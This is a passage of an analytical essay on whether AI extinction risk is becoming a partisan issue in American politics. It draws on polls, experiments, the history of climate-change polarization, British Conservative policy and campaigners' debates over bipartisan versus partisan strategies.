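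Democrats would need Republican votes to pass whatever they settle on. Even if every Democrat voted for it, an ordinary bill would need 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

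## What turns an issue partisan, and whether AI is following that course

Democrats can't pass an AI law over Trump's veto without dozens of Republican votes, so it matters whether Republicans come to see the danger as a Democratic cause. Between 2023 and 2026, Democrats probably went from less worried than Republicans to more worried. Four common explanations for why a party gap opens or reverses lead to different predictions about AI.

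| Explanation | Who should worry more about AI | When that should change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperament | Conservatives, in any country | Rarely, and slowly |
| Party cues | Supporters of the party whose leaders sound the alarm | After the leaders take sides |
| The president's party | Supporters of the party out of power | Around a change of president |
| Messengers | People who trust those giving the warnings | When different people start giving them |

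A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders from which supporters learn what people like them think. Several of these causes could apply at once.

### Caution about new machines

Psychologists often describe conservatives as people who prefer the familiar and react strongly to threats, which ought to make them wary of AI. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) tested this on Americans recruited online before ChatGPT came out. In the first of its five studies, 400 people said how comfortable they would be relying on AI to diagnose diseases or drive cars. The more socially conservative they were, the less comfortable they felt and the more risk they saw. The link was weak, with social conservatism alone explaining 1% to 4% of the variation in comfort.

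In the second study, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with 27 different tasks. Conservatives trusted it slightly less than liberals with serious tasks, such as flying a plane, but not with trivial ones, such as judging jokes. *Swipe right*, by Paul, Mohanty and colleagues, found conservatives more willing than liberals to accept an AI system's suggestions for films, music and recipes. They argue that people who dislike change also like consistency, and expect AI to suggest more of what they already chose. So the same dislike of change might lead someone to like a film recommender and distrust a driverless car.

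Neither paper is about superintelligence, but people in Castelo and Ward's first study read, before answering, that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and hurt people. Conservatism still had no statistically significant link with how risky they thought it was to rely on AI in general. By the study's estimate, someone one standard deviation more conservative than average (more conservative than about 84% of people) rated the risk 0.08 standard deviations higher.

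If Republicans and Democrats are 1.5 standard deviations apart in conservatism, they would differ by 0.12 standard deviations in how risky AI seems to them, or about 5 points on a yes-or-no question that 60% of people answer yes. With the stronger result for driverless cars, 0.22, the difference would be about 13 points. Temperament could therefore account for some or all of the ten-point Republican lead in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023. It can't explain the Democratic lead three years later, because temperaments don't reverse that fast.

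### Presidents and party leaders

Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has been asking 11 Americans a day since April 2024 how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) reports that average support among Republicans passed that among Democrats in December 2024 and stayed higher afterward.

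That was a month after Trump won and a month before he took office, so Republicans can't have been reacting to anything his administration had done. Jones suggests that people's support for a powerful new technology may depend on how much power their party has in Washington. His respondents are paid volunteers, and his sample of about 330 people a month is too small, once divided by party, to date the crossover precisely. Republicans had also received cues before the election, when their party's platform attacked Biden's AI order and Elon Musk campaigned for Trump.

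Jones's figures also show that something besides the presidency affected support. Average support rose until about April 2025, then fell by almost one point a year on a seven-point scale. If only the party in power mattered, Republican gains should have roughly offset Democratic losses.

A simple calculation shows how much the president's party would have to matter to explain the change in worry about AI. Let *t* be the Republican lead that comes from temperament and anything else that stays fixed. Add *p* to it when a Democrat is president and subtract *p* when a Republican is. Republicans led by 10 points in the Reuters/Ipsos poll under Biden and trailed by 11 in Politico's poll under Trump, so

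*t* + *p* = 10 and *t* − *p* = −11,

which gives *t* = −0.5 and *p* = 10.5. If the 3-point Republican lead in the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll replaces the 10, *t* is −4 and *p* is 7. Either way, who is president matters more than everything fixed put together.

But these polls asked different questions, and the same equations are wrong about the first Trump term. They imply that Democrats should have been much more worried than Republicans in April 2019, but Scott Rasmussen found Republicans more worried. Republicans also supported AI less than Democrats did in Brewer and colleagues' March 2020 survey. Trump had signed an order promoting American AI in February 2019, but presumably few voters noticed it. The president's party seems to affect opinion about AI only once people connect AI with the president.

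Even then, it doesn't affect everyone. The share of Republican local officials who wanted government to regulate AI rose by 25 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, while Biden was president.

The effect of party cues is hard to separate from the effect of holding power, because a president is also his party's most prominent spokesman. Comparing Trump's voters with one another helps a little, since they all have the same president. Those who identify with his MAGA movement, and presumably listen to him most, were keener than the rest to race China. If MAGA voters are the more conservative group, their temperament would be expected to make them less keen.

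The share of Republicans who said AI was moving too fast was 66% in YouGov's June poll and 54% in AP-NORC's, taken two weeks after Trump's "hoax" post. If the two polls are comparable, Trump's post might have been a strong enough cue to explain the drop.

The September quarrel can't have started the gap between the parties, however. In March, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that few leaders were taking a strong stand on AI. In a YouGov poll that month, Democrats were already nine points more worried than Republicans that a technology would end the human race. By then, Republicans had heard Trump praise AI but had heard much less from him about extinction.

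A cue from Trump can also increase support for safety measures. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan to let the federal government test advanced AI for national-security risks before release. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 77% favored the plan. Measuring how much Trump's name helped would require describing the same plan to a second group without mentioning him.

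The next few years should provide a better test of the two explanations. If Jones is right about power in Washington, Democrats should become slightly more supportive of AI after they take over Congress in January. If a Democrat then wins the presidency in 2028, Republicans should become the more worried party again, whatever their leaders say. If cues from party leaders matter more, Republicans will become the more worried party only if their leaders start warning about AI.

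### Who gives the warning

Conservatives have reasons to distrust many of the people who say AI could end humanity. Much of the money for research on the danger has come from effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. One of the movement's largest donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also gives heavily to Democrats. Anthropic, whose staff gave the loudest warnings of 2026, has publicly fought the Trump administration.

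This explanation doesn't easily explain why Republicans were at least as worried as Democrats in 2023, when many of the same people were giving the warnings. It also doesn't easily explain why Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic's reputation nearly the same in the 2026 Axios Harris poll. John Gerzema, who runs the polling firm, told Axios that large technology companies had leaned left for a decade and that the AI companies, except Anthropic, had since "all shifted to the right". Perhaps most Republicans don't yet associate the warnings with a particular company or movement.

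An experiment could settle much of this by giving everyone the same warning and changing only the party of the person who gives it. No published experiment appears to have done this for AI and extinction. The closest ones changed something else:

- In their experiment on candidates' AI policies, Toscano and Stone found that Trump voters strongly favored Republicans who would regulate AI companies, and Harris voters strongly favored Democrats who would. None of the candidates warned of extinction.
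- *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment that told people about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. This varies who misuses AI, so it can't show whose warnings people believe. The survey also asked whether to stop developing and using powerful AI systems immediately. In a group of 1,477 people who liked Republicans far more than Democrats, 41% said yes, though reading about deceptive uses may have raised the figure.
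- DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. When a short message said that the chatbot was biased against their party, it changed their minds 28% less than it did after a neutral message.

In the third experiment, ChatGPT's argument kept 72% of its effect when it carried a partisan label, which suggests that such a label might weaken a warning without destroying it. The loss might be larger or smaller if a person gave the warning, or if the claim were about the end of the world.

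Research on other subjects is mixed on whether the messenger matters. Baxter-King (2025) analyzed ten experiments on Covid-19 messages with 85,191 respondents. Endorsements from leaders, experts or celebrities divided people by party, backfired or did nothing. Facts and arguments, when they worked at all, moved Republicans and Democrats by similar amounts. *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?* is more encouraging for campaigners who can't choose their spokesmen, because in its experiment about the threat from China, both parties' views on foreign policy shifted in parallel whoever delivered the message.

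Republicans and Democrats were fighting bitterly over Covid by the time most of those experiments were run, whereas both were already wary of China. If that explains the difference, who delivers a message matters most after people have learned which side their party is on. AI extinction had not reached that point by the end of 2026, but Trump's and the Democrats' statements in September had taught people a good deal about where each party stood.

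### How the parties split over climate change

Campaigners who fear that AI safety will become partisan usually have climate change in mind. In 1997, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about 75% of Democrats said so, compared with about 40% of Republicans.

Environmentalism did not have to become partisan. The first President Bush, a Republican, signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated how the split happened so that AI campaigners could avoid a similar one. According to his account, summarized in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Democratic politicians in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans, who were still willing to listen. Several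 badly designed bills in the 1990s then gave fossil fuel companies an opening to ally with Republicans. Heninger concludes that partisanship made environmentalism less effective and did not make it more popular.

*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, written in the style of an academic referee's report, says this history has critical flaws and that the reviewer would have recommended rejecting it. An account based on the choices of a few people is also hard to test, since we can't observe how the 1980s would have gone if environmentalists had been friendlier. But better evidence supports part of the account.

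*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined almost 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage. Republicans became more skeptical of climate science as party leaders, especially Democrats, appeared more often in news about it. Big Think adds that these party cues came before the changes in opinion, and that the changes did not predict later cues. Because something else could still have caused both, Merkley and Stecula also showed about 3,000 people a statement about the scientific consensus, together with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The results again suggested that the cues influenced opinion.

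The usual explanation is that oil companies and conservative commentators taught Republicans to doubt climate change. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research center that often criticizes other environmentalists, thinks this leaves out much of what happened. It argues that coverage in mainstream conservative outlets was more mixed than people remember, and that Republicans mostly heard about the danger from politicians they disliked. These explanations can both be true, since a Republican who heard Al Gore give the warning and an oil company's expert dispute it had two reasons to doubt it.

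*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that voters depend on such signals because they can't check the science themselves. That must be even more true of AI extinction, since specialists themselves disagree about it.

Leaders don't control every belief. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives' exposure to political news was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change but had no effect on their doubts about evolution. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI. If the Republicans who follow politics most closely are also the most dismissive of the extinction warning, the doubt probably comes from leaders, but if attention to politics makes no difference, it probably comes from deeper convictions, such as religious belief.

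AI has already gone through some of the same stages as climate change. The public was worried before the parties divided, a president has called the danger a hoax, and the richest investors in the industry gave mainly to Republicans in 2026. But the gap between the parties is still much smaller. It was 11 points in Politico's September poll, about a third of the climate gap in 2008.

AI also differs from climate change in ways that might keep the partisan gap smaller. Oil companies mostly opposed climate rules in the 1990s, whereas AI companies are fighting one another over regulation, and both of their super PAC networks supported Republicans and Democrats. Republicans lead or jointly lead most of the main AI bills in Congress. New AI incidents could also arrive much faster than rising temperatures did. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that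 members changed what they said about climate in response to news stories and outside events, for better and for worse. An AI attack that shut down hospitals in Republican states would be hard to call a hoax, though each party might still blame the other for it.

### Britain and other countries

The British Conservative Party treated the warnings very differently. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, said in a speech that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, repeating the statement that Hinton and Altman had signed. A week later he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. There, the United States, China and 26 other countries, along with the European Union, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

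Sunak also set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI. But he took a conservative position on regulation, saying that Britain should not rush into it and that people didn't need to lose sleep over extinction yet.

His example shows that a party of the right can take up the warning when its leader chooses to. This fits the explanation based on party cues better than the idea that conservatives reject the danger by nature. Labour kept the institute after winning power in 2024, although it later changed the name to the AI Security Institute. In December 2025 more than 100 members of Parliament and the House of Lords, from several parties, called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Des Browne, a former Labour defense secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, were among them.

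It is much less clear whether Conservative voters followed Sunak. NatCen, the research institute that runs the British Social Attitudes survey, identifies a gap in existing research on how political ideology influences attitudes to AI. It also summarizes American studies in which conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight. A British Conservative could think the same way, and Sunak's position was similar.

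A larger survey suggests that whether people are on the left or the right makes little difference to their support for AI rules in general. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that put safety first. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States.

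How risky people thought AI was predicted their support for regulation, but left-right ideology and trust in government did not. This fits poorly with the temperament explanation, which predicts a left-right difference in any country, and with the claim that people want regulation when they trust those in charge.

But Americans were only 14% of the sample, so a party divide found only in the United States could disappear in the combined figures. The survey also took place nine months before Trump's "hoax" post. Its questions were about AI in workplaces, policing and war, and a voter can want careful rules for police cameras without ever thinking about extinction.

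*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Green voters in Germany and Democrats in the United States were more likely than other voters to want AI systems moderated for purposes such as safety and reducing bias. The paper attributes this to cues from party leaders, because the pattern matches what those leaders say. But people who care about bias could equally be joining parties that already care about it.

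### Bipartisan caution or partisan champions

Campaigners disagree about how to respond, and many want to keep AI safety away from party politics. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that "a polarized issue is a stalled issue" and blames climate activists for commenting on every other cause of the day. In its account, Republicans who might have listened rejected climate policy because they concluded that it came with everything else on the left. On this view, AI campaigners should talk only about AI.

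*Preventing AI Safety Politicization* offers the ozone layer as a model. Campaigners presented it as a clear moral issue and a technical problem, and it largely stayed out of the culture war. But this account gives the campaigners too much credit, because the main manufacturers of ozone-damaging chemicals could sell substitutes. Nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would satisfy OpenAI's investors.

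The single-issue approach has other drawbacks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues found that messages about jobs and relationships raised concern about AI more than messages about extinction did, so campaigners who refuse to discuss anything else may give up their most effective messages. Appealing to conservatives through their own values may not work either. Castelo and Ward tested this with 200 conservatives. Some read an argument for AI in healthcare based on purity, tradition and patriotism, while the others read one based on fairness and care, and the two groups ended up equally supportive. The arguments were meant to increase support for AI, so the result is only indirect evidence about warnings, but it is a reason to doubt that brief appeals to religion and patriotism will persuade conservatives.

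A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* thinks campaigners have courted the wrong side, because plenty of people on the left already fear that AI could kill everyone, while the right favors industry and war. That description of the right is too simple, since many Republicans have sponsored AI safety bills. *The Current AI Strategic Landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction could form a united front. It describes the main contest as the public and experts against corporations and governments, which increasingly want AI to develop faster.

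*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a short LessWrong post from 30 November 2026, makes the boldest argument for accepting partisan champions. garrison says that when an issue is already popular, a politician who embraces it gains support and the issue loses none. garrison gives several examples. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his immigration crackdown in Minneapolis after fierce partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. Republican attacks on Biden's handling of the border didn't make him want looser controls. And when Bernie Sanders criticized Flock cameras, which record license plates, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed.

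In garrison's view, Trump may be the only person who could bring about a pause, and the way to persuade him is to make AI matter more to voters. That requires people with large audiences, many of whom are partisan.

garrison chose real examples that fit the argument, but climate change doesn't fit it. According to Heninger, environmentalism was also popular at first and still became partisan. Merkley and Stecula's results suggest that Republicans grew more skeptical because Democrats championed the issue. garrison could answer that this skepticism grew over many years, whereas a pause needs only one frightened president. Voters also notice higher prices or federal agents in the street more easily than a risk of extinction, so a politician who ignores the risk may not lose votes for it.

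Another problem with the tariff example is that share prices soared when Trump paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025, whereas a pause in AI development would probably make them fall. As garrison admits, getting Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market would be "exceedingly difficult".

Climate policy also shows that a law passed by one party may not last. Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history in 2022, and Republicans repealed much of it three years later. Neither bill received a single vote from the other party. Wind farms built with three years of subsidies remain after the subsidies end, but a three-year ban on superintelligence would only postpone the danger unless researchers used the time to solve the alignment problem.

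The two sides agree on more than readers might expect from their titles. garrison thinks it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety, and wants donors to fund both right-wing and left-wing groups that take the risk seriously. Someone who wants a bipartisan movement could support that, but would still disagree with garrison about whether to welcome a speech by Bernie Sanders.
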